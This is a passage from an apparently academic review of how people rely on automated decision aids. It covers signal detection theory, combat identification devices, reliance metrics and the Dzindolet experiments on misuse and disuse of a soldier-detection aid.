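Without improving the aid's sensitivity, an engineer could make its criterion stricter, so that it wrongly reported only 1 per cent of friendly contacts as hostile. Its hit rate would fall from 90 to about 59 per cent. It would then produce about 40 reports, of which 30 would be true, and the crew could check them all. They would find more than twice as many hostile contacts as with the original setting, even though the original gives the widest gap between the aid's hit rate and its false alarm rate. A crew with time to check all 140 reports from the original setting would prefer it, because they would find 45 hostile contacts.

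Sorkin and Woods concluded that performance depends heavily on how the person's monitoring strategy interacts with the aid's criterion, and that adjusting this criterion to the person's workload can improve performance greatly. Their analysis also allows for cases where the person and the machine receive some of the same noisy information. An operator who sees the same blurred image as the aid is less able to catch its errors than an operator with a separate source of information.

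One response is to let users adjust the criterion themselves, since they know how busy they are. Botzer and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Lehto and colleagues in which people who set their own thresholds performed almost as well as people with automatically optimised ones, but moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time.

In two experiments, Botzer and colleagues had people set the threshold of a device that flagged faulty products. Everyone knew how common faults were and what each outcome was worth. Some also learned how often the device flagged faulty and intact products, while others learned how often a product was faulty when the device flagged it and when it did not. No group chose the best thresholds, but the last group came closest. Their information was equivalent to the 32 per cent figure in the air-defence example, which people can use directly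 in the decision, whereas they must first combine the 90 per cent figure with the base rate.

### How far people fall short of the ideal user

To find out how well people combine an aid's advice with their own evidence, researchers need to know how well an ideal user would do. If the aid reports the strength of its evidence, the ideal user averages it with their own, giving more weight to whichever is more sensitive. When the errors of the two are unrelated, the result is

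d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

A person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could together reach a d′ of 3.6, or about 96 per cent correct. If the aid gives only a yes-or-no answer, the person does best by shifting their criterion after each answer, as in the air-defence example, and the pair would then be about 95 per cent correct.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements. Participants, recruited at an Australian university, played geologists sorting a fictional mineral. They judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in each pattern, when the true odds for each dot were 52 to 48. An aid gave its answer before the pattern appeared. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93 per cent of the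 time, and participants learned after each trial whether their own answer had been right.

Across three experiments with 113 people, the aid raised accuracy from about 84 per cent to about 90 per cent, but participants would have reached 93 per cent by copying its answer every time. They fell short even though they had been told how accurate the aid was and had received feedback on their own answers.

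In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have used a simple rule, such as deferring to the aid when the number was high and trusting themselves when it was low. But they did no better than participants who received only the word "blue" or "orange", and apparently ignored the number. Adding a points system in the third experiment made no clear difference either.

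The results came closest to a model in which people settle each disagreement at random, siding with the aid 93 per cent of the time because that is how often it is right. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use this model to forecast roughly how much an aid will help. They doubt that people decide this way, because participants' criteria after each of the aid's answers did not fit the model. A better explanation may be that people shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. The ideal shift was about 1.19 standard deviations, and participants shifted by about half that, 0.54 after one answer and 0.60 after the other. Another model, in which each person defers to the aid at their own fixed rate, fitted the data equally well. Bartlett and McCarley found it less plausible because it would mean that people had no common tendency.

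A more realistic task produced worse results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife, again with an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Their performance came closest to that of someone who tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the aid. Changing the timing of the advice, participants' certainty about the target or how often bags contained a knife made little difference.

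People seem to combine their judgement with another person's more easily than with a machine's. In a 2020 talk, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley reported that people working with an automated aid were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. The difficulty of combining two uncertain judgements therefore cannot fully explain the poor results with machines.

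The 2026 study *Leaving money on the table* examined how the shortfall depends on the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Its 127 participants performed a signal detection task with and without an aid, and both factors varied between participants. People always fell short of the ideal, but they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they most need to rely on the aid. The researchers concluded that people fail to increase their reliance enough when the aid gets better or the task gets harder.

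The mathematics shows how costly this can be. The study's online supplement sets out how to calculate the ideal criterion after each answer. When "yes" and "no" cases are equally common and both errors equally bad, and the aid is right with probability r on both kinds of case, the ideal shift is

ln(r/(1 − r)) / d′(person)

A more reliable aid increases the top of this fraction, and a harder task decreases the bottom, so the shift should be larger in both cases. The table shows what would happen to someone who always shifted by 0.57 standard deviations, the average in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments.

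| Aid's accuracy | Person's accuracy alone | Ideal shift | Correct with ideal shift | Correct with shift of 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84% | 0.55 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 93% | 84% | 1.29 | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| 75% | 69% | 1.10 | 77.7% | 76.1% |
| 93% | 69% | 2.59 | 93.0% | 83.1% |

The same habit doesn't lower a person's score when the aid is mediocre and the task is easy, but it lowers the score by 10 percentage points when the aid is good and the task is hard. An observer who saw this person only in the first situation would conclude they relied on the aid perfectly. Real people adjust somewhat, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than predict anyone's score.

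Wrong answers in these experiments harmed nobody, as in most research on trust calibration, so the experiments do not show how large the loss would be among trained operators who face serious consequences.

### Relying too much or at the wrong times

Studies of AI advice often define appropriate reliance as accepting the advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. When a person with an AI system does worse than the system alone, researchers conclude that the person relied on it too little. But they often find that most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that the person relied on it too much.

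Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by separating how often people follow the advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI system in which the person follows its advice. Agreements do not count because the final answer would be the same either way. To apply the definition, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without the advice.

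In the earlier example of easy and hard images, the person and the aid would disagree on about 26 of every 100 images if their errors were unrelated. About 20 of those 26 would be hard. The ideal user, who follows the aid only on hard images, would therefore follow it in about 78 per cent of disagreements.

Suppose Anna and Ben both have the skills of the person in that example. Anna always follows the aid and scores 90 per cent. Ben follows it in 78 per cent of disagreements, as often as the ideal user, but ignores whether the image is easy or hard. He scores 88 per cent.

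Guo and colleagues split these losses into two parts by calculating the best score possible at a person's level of reliance. The reliance loss is the gap between the ideal user's score and this best possible score, and it comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the best possible score and the person's actual score, and it comes from following the aid on the wrong occasions. Anna loses 4 percentage points, all of them reliance loss, because nobody who always follows the aid can score more than 90 per cent. Ben loses about 6 points, all of them discrimination loss.

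Ben's results show the same contradiction. He seems to rely on the aid too little, because he does worse than the aid does alone, but also too much, because about two-thirds of his errors come from accepting wrong advice. His problem is that he does not distinguish easy images from hard ones, and telling him to follow the aid more or less often would not address that.

Guo and colleagues measure both losses by their effect on results, because the same departure from the ideal reliance level can affect results a great deal or not at all. If the person and the aid were both guessing, for example, every reliance level would produce the same score. Guo and colleagues also compare the losses with the most a person could gain by combining their own judgement with the aid's. In the image example, this is 4 points, the difference between the ideal user's 94 per cent and the aid's 90 per cent alone.

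They then reanalysed three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal user could have improved on it only slightly by also considering their own judgement. Participants who saw the system's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw coloured highlights explaining its answers, but the two groups had similar reliance losses.

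The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from an American law-school admission test and an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People using the system did better than people or the system alone. Adding explanations did not improve performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the system more often than the ideal user would, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the gap between participants and the ideal user came from following the system on the wrong questions.

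In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people estimated the probability that a defendant would be arrested again and also predicted yes or no. Relative to what was possible, they did better on the probabilities than on the yes-or-no predictions. They evidently failed to use some of what they knew when they turned an estimate into a decision, which is the step where the response criterion matters.

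These comparisons depend on how the researchers construct the ideal user. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, an ideal user calculated directly from the data in effect knows who was right each time. That standard is closer to the impossible 98 per cent in the image example than to the achievable 94 per cent, so it can make people's discrimination look worse than it is. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated a less demanding ideal user by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions. The method also requires agreed outcomes and payoffs, and Benk and Sokol object that many real decisions have neither.

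## Why users are said to need an accurate picture of capabilities and limits

The ideal user of an automated aid knows how accurate it is in each situation, and several writers conclude that real users need this knowledge too, at least when mistakes are serious. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report on the US military's plans for AI, argues that people can judge how far to rely on an intelligent system only if they understand what it can and cannot do in a given mission. For example, a soldier driving in a partly unmanned convoy needs to know what the system will do when it meets an obstacle. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly argues that lawyers who use AI can check its work in proportion to the risk only if they know its strengths and weaknesses on each task.

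The argument has five premises:

1. The machine fails more often in some conditions than in others.
2. The user can follow the machine or override it.
3. The user's picture of the machine guides that choice.
4. Wrong choices in either direction do grave harm.
5. The user can acquire an accurate picture and apply it in time.

The conclusion is that users in high-risk settings need an accurate picture of the machine's capabilities and limits, but the premises show only that such a picture would help. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nothing else would protect people equally well.

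### What silence from a transponder means

Combat identification devices, which help soldiers tell friends from enemies, show how much the conditions can matter. A common type sends a coded signal to a target, and a friend with a working transponder replies automatically. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes a version for ground vehicles that takes less than a second. If the target replies, a light in the gunner's sight indicates a friend; otherwise, a voice message reports the target as unknown.

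*Avoiding Fratricide*, a 1993 chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes devices that identify targets by their transponder replies as "really just friend identifiers", because they cannot confirm that a target is an enemy. A reply is strong evidence that the target is a friend, provided the enemy cannot fake it. A target that does not reply may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken. Hills can also block the signal, and dust or humidity can disrupt it.

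Suppose a crew queries 20 enemies and 80 friends. All the friends carry transponders that answer 99 per cent of the time, so on average 0.8 friends stay silent along with the 20 enemies. A target that doesn't answer is then an enemy about 96 per cent of the time. If 30 of the friends instead belong to an allied force without transponders, that figure falls to about 40 per cent.

| | All 80 friends have transponders | 30 friends lack transponders |
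|---|---|---|
| Silent enemies | 20 | 20 |
| Silent friends | 0.8 | 30.5 |
| Chance that an unknown is an enemy | 96% | 40% |

The device works as before, but a crew that shot at every unknown would now hit more friends than enemies. Adding 20 civilians to the case where every friend has a transponder would similarly lower the chance that an unknown is an enemy, from 96 to 49 per cent.

If shooting a friend is five times as bad as letting an enemy go, the crew should fire only when the chance that the target is an enemy exceeds five in six, or about 83 per cent. They should therefore fire at unknowns when every friend has a transponder and hold fire when 30 do not. The right choice changes when the number of friends without transponders rises from three to four, because the chance that an unknown is an enemy falls from 84 to 81 per cent.

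A crew that knew only the transponders' 99 per cent answer rate would miss this. They also need to know which other forces in the area carry transponders. That can be hard to establish in a hurriedly assembled coalition, and the crew may not be able to tell from a vehicle's appearance. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, America's Syrian allies in the 1991 Gulf War had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy.

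A device's value also depends on what else its users check. According to the same chapter, 90 per cent reliability would be adequate for a device that adds a final check to existing procedures, but disastrous for one that replaces them.

### Harm in both directions

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the Gulf War. Abraham, in *Iran war* (December 2026), counts at least four American fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire in the current war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences apparently shot down three in March, and another American aircraft apparently hit the fourth on 4 December. All the crews survived. It is not yet clear whether a misread identification device caused any of these losses.

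Holding fire can also lead to deaths. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* points out that enemies whom soldiers mistake for friends can manoeuvre unhindered, and that operations may have to pause while soldiers identify unknown forces. *Avoiding Fratricide* argues that stricter precautions against friendly fire reduce total losses at first but eventually increase them, because the enemy inflicts more casualties.

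Knowing a machine's capabilities and limits is most useful when both kinds of error are serious enough that the knowledge could change the decision. If shooting a friend were 50 times as bad as missing an enemy, the crew should fire only when the probability that the target is an enemy is above 98 per cent. They should then hold fire on every unknown, whether or not all their friends had transponders, so knowing who carried one would not affect their decision. Similarly, people who can easily leave a building should go whenever the fire alarm sounds, even if they have no idea how often it is wrong.

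### Users who cannot override the machine or do not act on what they know

Some users have no time to override a machine. In 2003, a Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down. An officer had ordered the launchers "to ready". Konaev and colleagues explain that the system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused it to fire a few seconds later. After that, knowing about the system's errors could hardly have helped.

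An accurate picture could have helped earlier, when someone had to choose the mode or give the order. This objection therefore changes who needs the picture and when. A commander may need it hours before an engagement, and a designer years before. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from a NATO research meeting, notes that the form of human involvement and the reasons for it vary with the use and the type of system.

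Equipment also affects how much time users have to decide. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes air-defence exercises in which crews with the shortest-range weapons made identification errors most often. A crew with a Vulcan gun cannot engage a jet until the jet is almost overhead. A longer range makes targets harder to recognise but can leave more time to decide.

Even users with enough time may be guided by something other than their picture of the machine. In the same kind of exercise, after an attack by "hostile" aircraft, gunners were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. This can be rational, since an attack can be evidence that more enemies are nearby. But two crews with the same knowledge of a device may therefore respond to it differently.

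Researchers at USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found a gap between how much aviators said they trusted automation and how they used it. Aviators delegated more to the automation in dynamic tasks such as tracking, and followed its prompts more when their workload was high. The study measured trust, so it does not directly show what the aviators would have done if they had known more about the automation's errors.

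Bryant and Smith tested this more directly. In a simulated infantry task, people shot more friendly soldiers when a map of friendly positions was ten seconds out of date, and telling them about the delay made no clear difference. This may be because a soldier who knows that a position is old still does not know where the friendly soldier is now. To act on a known limit, users also need a better source of information or a safe alternative, such as holding fire.

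### Learning about rare failures and changing systems

Users often learn about a machine by using it, which works poorly when failures are rare. If a machine fails on average once in 1,000 uses, someone who has used it 500 times has a 61 per cent chance of never having seen a failure. Even 300 uses without a failure are weak evidence of high reliability, because a machine that fails on average once in 100 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of such a run.

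*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between people's reliance on a system and the reliance that independent evidence would justify. Repeated success encourages reliance, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it.

Manufacturers and armies can run many more trials than any one user and tell users the results. A machine that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. But trials show only how a machine performs in conditions like those tested. Konaev and colleagues give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but coped poorly with people who crossed the road unexpectedly or walked beside a bicycle.

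Systems that learn from data can change after users have come to know them. Konaev and colleagues warn against treating the trustworthiness of such systems as permanent, since some keep changing during use. Suppose an update makes an image-recognition aid better in dust but worse at night. Experienced users might then reject good advice in dust and accept bad advice at night, while a newcomer would have no habits from the old version.

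Users can revise their picture of a system's capabilities and limits if its owner holds it fixed between updates, tests each new version and tells them what has changed. If the system changes continuously during use, even an accurate description may soon be out of date. Whether users can acquire an accurate picture therefore depends partly on the people who build and maintain the system.

### Rules and engineered limits

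Rules can protect people without requiring each user to understand the machine. Military rules of engagement set out when soldiers may fire and how to treat a target they cannot identify. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes how these rules vary with the consequences of each mistake. Defenders of an aircraft carrier presume an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show otherwise, because one successful attack could disable the ship. Fighter pilots defending a large area presume an unknown aircraft may be friendly, because other defences can stop an intruder they let pass.

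The transponder example shows how much such a rule can achieve. Suppose each missed enemy counts as one unit of harm, each friend shot counts as five, and the two situations in the table above are equally common. The crew can either apply a fixed rule to unknowns or learn each time whether every friend has a transponder.

| Policy towards unknowns | Harm when all friends have transponders | Harm when 30 lack them | Average harm |
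|---|---|---|---|
| Always fire | 4 | 152.5 | 78.25 |
| Always hold fire | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fire only when all friends have transponders | 4 | 20 | 12 |

A simple order to hold fire removes most of the harm of always firing, and knowing who has transponders removes a little more. The figures depend on the assumed harms, but they show that a crude rule can be nearly as good as detailed knowledge. Somebody still has to choose the right rule, and a commander who wrongly assumed that every friend had a transponder might order crews to fire at all unknowns, with terrible results.

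Rules can also make users check the machine. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) proposes requiring people to consider questions such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" This could help someone who did not already suspect an error, but only if they had time to answer and other evidence to consult.

Engineers can go further and make some dangerous choices impossible. Some military analysts have proposed limiting a weapon's range to the distance at which its users can reliably identify targets. This would prevent a crew from firing at an unidentified distant target, however sure they felt. But *Avoiding Fratricide* points out that it would also prevent them from firing when the situation made a distant target's identity obvious.

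For robots that work close to people, physical limits have a clearer advantage. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, explain that smooth shapes, low inertia and yielding materials can make a collision less harmful even when the robot fails to avoid it. This protects a visitor who knows nothing about the robot as well as its trained operator. They express the safety margin for contact force as

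ρ = 1 − F / F_max

where F is the force of the contact and F_max is the largest force allowed for that person and situation. If a robot presses with 60 newtons and the limit is 80, the margin is 0.25. If it touches someone more fragile, for whom the limit is 40, the margin is −0.5 and the contact is unsafe. Because people may move in unexpected ways, Pagliarani and colleagues propose that the robot act only if a cautious estimate of the margin is positive, and otherwise switch to a predefined fallback.

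Such protection depends on how accurately engineers model contact and injury. A limit that suits an adult may be far too high near the head of a premature infant, and clamping or sharp tools require separate limits. A robot that looks soft can still strike hard if it moves fast or releases stored elastic energy. Stricter limits also make a robot less useful, since one that stops whenever someone comes near cannot help with tasks that require touch. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore argue that people also need accurate expectations of what a robot can do. Force limits also do not protect against bad advice, such as when a diagnostic aid fails to report a tumour.

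Organisations provide another safeguard. Konaev and colleagues note that military safety procedures determine whether a faulty system may return to use, whatever its operator thinks of it. Rules, limits and procedures work best against foreseen dangers. Users' own knowledge matters most when the danger was not foreseen, because they must recognise that the rule or limit was not designed for their situation.

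### Decisions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol object to the way researchers frame calibration. They argue that it assumes a known right answer, a stable standard, and a fixed problem whose goals and options are already known. The standard may not be stable, however, because an AI system may change what its user wants. They call problems that meet these conditions "small-world" and contrast them with "large-world" problems, in which people do not know all the possible outcomes and cannot find them out.

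They also argue that following a machine's advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker choosing between two paths could instead wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. A study that records only whether the hiker accepts the advice leaves out these choices. Chiou and Lee raise a related concern in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, that increasingly capable and interactive AI challenges the older model of a machine doing a well-defined task under human supervision.

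One reply is that researchers should define the decision more carefully, as Guo and colleagues do when they calculate an ideal user's score. According to Benk and Sokol, Jessica Hullman and colleagues found that studies of AI-assisted decisions often leave the problem underspecified. In their view, a study that doesn't define the problem can describe what people did but has weak grounds for judging whether they should have done it.

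Benk and Sokol answer that this method works only when the decision problem is already settled, which excludes the settings of most interest. They are right that a formula cannot supply missing goals. But a researcher who cannot say what a better choice would have been has no basis for claiming that someone relied on a machine too much.

The objection weakens the argument for accurate knowledge only in large-world problems, not in small-world ones such as identifying a vehicle. Even in a large-world problem, users benefit from knowing which question the machine answers. If the hiker had known that the system compared only the lengths of the paths, they would have had a reason to ask about shelter. Nobody needs to know the best path to tell the hiker this, though it would not help the hiker decide how to weigh speed against shelter.

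### Settings that satisfy the premises

The argument is strongest when the machine's reliability varies with the situation, the user has time and means to respond, trusting too much and trusting too little are both serious errors, and someone can establish what the right answer was. Several familiar settings meet only some of these conditions.

| Setting | Can the user intervene in time? | Is there a right answer? | Who needs the accurate picture? |
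|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's officer with a satellite receiver | Usually | Yes, the ship's position | The officer |
| Tank crew with an identification device | Sometimes, within seconds | Yes, friend or not | The crew, before the battle |
| Air-defence system in automatic mode | Often not | Yes, friend or not | Mainly whoever chooses the mode |
| Visitor near a force-limited robot | Not reliably | Yes, whether contact is safe | Mainly the designers |
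| Doctor with advice on whether to operate | Usually | Only for parts of the decision | The doctor, for those parts |

The Royal Majesty case fits the argument especially well because the ship's officers had the time and the means to discover the error. They did not know the receiver's condition at that moment, and they could not have learned it from a general understanding of its limits without looking at the display.

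## The experiments of Dzindolet and colleagues

People who argue for giving users an accurate picture of a machine assume that users who know more about its errors will judge better when to follow it. Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University, ran a series of experiments around 2000 that cast doubt on this assumption. She worked with Linda Pierce of the US Army Research Laboratory, Hall Beck of Appalachian State University and others. In all the experiments, students looked for a camouflaged soldier with help from a computer program.

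### The soldier-detection task

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed each student about 200 slides of terrain at the Fort Sill Army post. About half the slides contained one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees, and the rest showed only terrain. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second, long enough to spot some soldiers easily but not others.

The researchers introduced the aid to students as a "contrast detector". It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Students said whether a soldier was in the slide, taking as long as they liked. They then rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "highly confident" to "not at all confident". The researchers told them that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious errors.

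Half the slides contained a soldier and both kinds of error counted the same, so the best response criterion was neutral and students only had to pick the more likely answer. This makes the results easy to score, but also makes the task simpler than an air-defence crew's.

The students also had no way to check the aid, because the photograph was gone by the time they answered. They could fail to weigh what they had glimpsed against the aid's answer, but they had no chance to make the mistake of the Royal Majesty's officers, who did not look for further evidence.

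The researchers used two versions of the task, which differed in when students saw the aid's answer and in how the researchers measured reliance.

| | Aid's answer comes first | Aid's answer comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What students have to go on | Their own glimpse and the aid's answer | Their own glimpse only |
| Measure of reliance | Error rates on slides the aid got wrong and on slides it got right | One choice, after all the slides, of whose answers will earn a reward |
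| Researchers' conclusion | More misuse than disuse | Mostly disuse |

### Advice before the user's answer

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) reports an experiment in which the aid gave its answer first. Ninety-one students viewed 226 slides, either alone or with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. The published statistics suggest that 68 students had an aid, about 23 for each level of accuracy. The researchers told these students early on how accurate their aid was.

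They defined misuse as the students' error rate on slides that the aid got wrong, and disuse as their error rate on slides that it got right. The rates were .27 and .13, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Misuse exceeded disuse whichever aid the students had.

A fairly accurate aid gives far more good advice than bad, so rejecting good advice can cause most of the students' errors even if their error rate is low on the slides the aid gets right. The table applies the two overall rates to 200 slides with each aid.

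| Aid's accuracy | Slides aid gets wrong | Student's errors on these | Slides aid gets right | Student's errors on these | Student's total errors | Errors from copying the aid every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 5 | 180 | 23 | 29 | 20 |
| 75% | 50 | 14 | 150 | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| 60% | 80 | 22 | 120 | 16 | 37 | 80 |

With the best aid, 23 of the student's 28 errors would occur on slides where the aid was right. Training that made this student more sceptical of the aid could prevent at most the other five errors and might add to the 23. Most of the errors would occur on slides the aid got wrong only if its accuracy fell below 67.5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, because students' actual error rates may have differed between aids.

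The published rates also differ from simple percentages of wrong answers, because the researchers calculated them by subtracting the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve from 1. The curve plots hits against false alarms as the response criterion moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that, given one slide with a soldier and one without, someone will rate the first as more likely to contain a soldier. A rate of .27 therefore means that students would put such a pair in the wrong order 27 per cent of the time.

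Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory and a neutral criterion, a rate of .27 corresponds to about 33 per cent wrong answers, and .13 to about 21 per cent. A student with the 90 per cent aid would then make about 7 errors on slides the aid got wrong and 38 on slides it got right, which strengthens the point.

A simple model shows how much the aid may have influenced students. Suppose a student copies the aid on a fraction *f* of slides, picked at random, and on the rest answers alone with an error rate of *e*. The student's error rates are then

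error rate when the aid is wrong = f + (1 − f)e

error rate when the aid is right = (1 − f)e

The difference between the two is f. If we read the published rates as plain percentages, students copied the aid on 14 per cent of slides and were wrong on about 15 per cent of the others. With the converted rates, the figures are 12 and 24 per cent.

On either set of figures, a student who could not tell which slides they judged well should always have copied the 90 per cent aid and never copied the 60 per cent aid. Copying on one slide in seven meant relying too little on the better aid and too much on the worse one. With either aid, the error rate would still be higher on slides the aid got wrong than on those it got right, and the researchers' measure would show more misuse than disuse.

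Someone who copied the aid on every slide would score even worse on this measure. They would be wrong on every slide the aid got wrong and on none that it got right, which is the greatest misuse possible. But with the 90 per cent aid, they would make 20 errors, while a student with the average rates would make 29. The measure is based on how the advice turned out, so it doesn't show whether following it was reasonable.

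The model also assumes that different slides are difficult for the student and the aid. If a shadow shaped like a person misled both, the student's error rate would be higher on slides the aid got wrong, even if the student never looked at its answers. The students who worked alone provide a check, because their error rate on the slides an aid got wrong shows how hard those slides were without its advice.

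### Whether a better aid led to more reliance

Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that students did not rely more on the more accurate aids. This matters more for calibration than the difference between .27 and .13, because the students were in a good position to adjust their reliance. They knew roughly how often their aid was right, and an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time is not much better than chance.

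The researchers suggest that students might have adjusted their reliance if they had received feedback after every slide and not just a figure near the start. The experiment was also small, with about 23 students per aid. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was large, about 0.8 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy on reliance.

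Other experiments have produced conflicting results about this effect. Dzindolet and colleagues cite work by Victor Riley, and by Neville Moray and two colleagues, in which people were more likely to over-rely on a system when it was more reliable. By contrast, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that whether reliability stayed constant mattered more than how high it was. Their participants performed two flight-simulation tasks by hand while monitoring an automated system that performed a third.

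Participants relied too much on their system whether it was right 87.5 per cent of the time throughout or only 56.25 per cent. Others had a system that switched between these two levels every ten minutes, and they relied on it appropriately. In a later paper, the same researchers proposed that everyone had started with similar trust, and that the changes in performance had made the last group more sceptical. If so, people may notice a change in a machine's accuracy more readily than a constant level, however low.

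### Choosing whose answers earn the reward

In experiments that Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe first reported in 1999, students gave their answer and rated their confidence before they saw what the contrast detector displayed. After all 200 slides, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the detector had made. They then offered every student 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Students had to choose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count, and explain why in writing.

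Even among students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81 per cent chose to rely on their own decisions. In a similar experiment, 67 per cent ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

Choosing to be paid for their own answers cost the students very little. If a student made 40 errors on the 200 slides and the aid made 20, ten randomly chosen trials would earn $4.00 on average with the student's answers and $4.50 with the aid's. The student would give up 50 cents' worth of cafeteria food, and might accept that loss to be paid for their own work.

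The written reasons suggest that some students thought this way. In one of the experiments, only 23 per cent justified disuse by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". This reason would have mattered little if the aid had been helping them avoid shooting someone on their own side. The choice of reward therefore reflects more than trust, and some students who rejected the aid may have trusted it well enough.

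Among the students who learned that the aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71 per cent said they relied on themselves because they would not earn more with the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that these students had an illusion of control. They may have, but preferring one's own answers to equally good ones is not disuse, because it does not reduce accuracy.

Students also had to accept or reject all the aid's answers as a set. They could not keep their own answers only for the slides on which they had clearly seen a soldier, although their confidence ratings could have identified these slides.

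### Machines and people as advisers

The researchers used the same task to compare a machine's advice with a person's. In one experiment, they told half the students that they would see the contrast detector's decisions and the other half that they would see the previous participant's. They also warned the students that neither adviser was perfect. Before starting, students estimated how many errors their adviser would make on the 200 slides.

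On average, the students expected the machine to make 14.19 errors (93 per cent correct) and the person to make 46.17 (77 per cent correct). Both advisers would do the same job on the same photographs, and the students had not yet seen either at work, so the estimates reflect what they believed about machines and people in general.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) report three experiments with nearly 275 Cameron University students, who generally preferred to rely on themselves. Their stated opinions favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to disuse the automated aids.

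The students' sense of fairness does not explain this. Dzindolet and colleagues report that 44 per cent of students with a human adviser gave a moral reason for relying on themselves, compared with 17 per cent of those with a machine. If such reasons had determined their choices, students would have rejected the human adviser more often than the machine.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) attributed their findings to people's expectation that automation will be nearly perfect. For example, an adviser's 30 errors would disappoint students advised by a machine, because that is twice as many as they expected, but would impress students advised by a person, because it is about a third fewer than they expected.

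This also shows how much accurate measurements of trust can vary with their timing. A researcher who asked these students for their expectations before the first slide might have worried about overtrust, while one who looked only at their choices after the last slide would have seen undertrust.

In a 2000 experiment, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that students were less likely to disuse the contrast detector in favor of their own answers when they received feedback about its superior performance, whether after each slide, at the end, or both. The feedback included totals or results but no explanation of the aid's errors.

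### Whether the order of advice explains the difference

Dzindolet and colleagues compare the two versions of the task and conclude that early advice encourages automation bias. Misuse was more common than disuse when students saw the aid's answer first, but the researchers found disuse when students saw it only after committing to their own answer. The report presents this comparison as indirect evidence.

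The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of order, because the two versions differ in more than the order of advice. In one, the researchers inferred reliance from errors on hundreds of separate slides, and students could let the aid influence them a little or a lot. In the other, the researchers recorded one all-or-nothing choice about money, often after telling students the final scores. Any of these differences might have affected the results. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to vary it within one experiment and measure reliance the same way in both conditions.

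The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem. In the illustration above, a student who saw the 90 per cent aid's answers first would still make about nine more errors than if they had always copied it. That student would be relying too little on a good aid, just as the students who turned it down for coupons did. The label "misuse" comes from comparing two error rates, and would apply to this student even though more reliance would have improved their score.

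### Errors seen and errors counted

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) looked more closely at trust. They ran three studies with Cameron University students, again using the Fort Sill slides and an automated aid. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) report in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a US defence research programme, that the studies measured confidence, trust and reliance after the instructions and again after the 200 trials.

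At first, students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, which fits the earlier estimate of 14 errors in 200. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Their trust had fallen too far, because a reliable aid also makes some errors and these students had presumably expected a few.

The second study varied the feedback students received and whether they could see the aid's individual decisions. A student who is told that the aid made 20 errors and they made 40 has good reason to rely on it. But a student who sees the aid answer "absent" just after seeing a soldier in the open may conclude that it is useless, even if the totals would be just as favourable.

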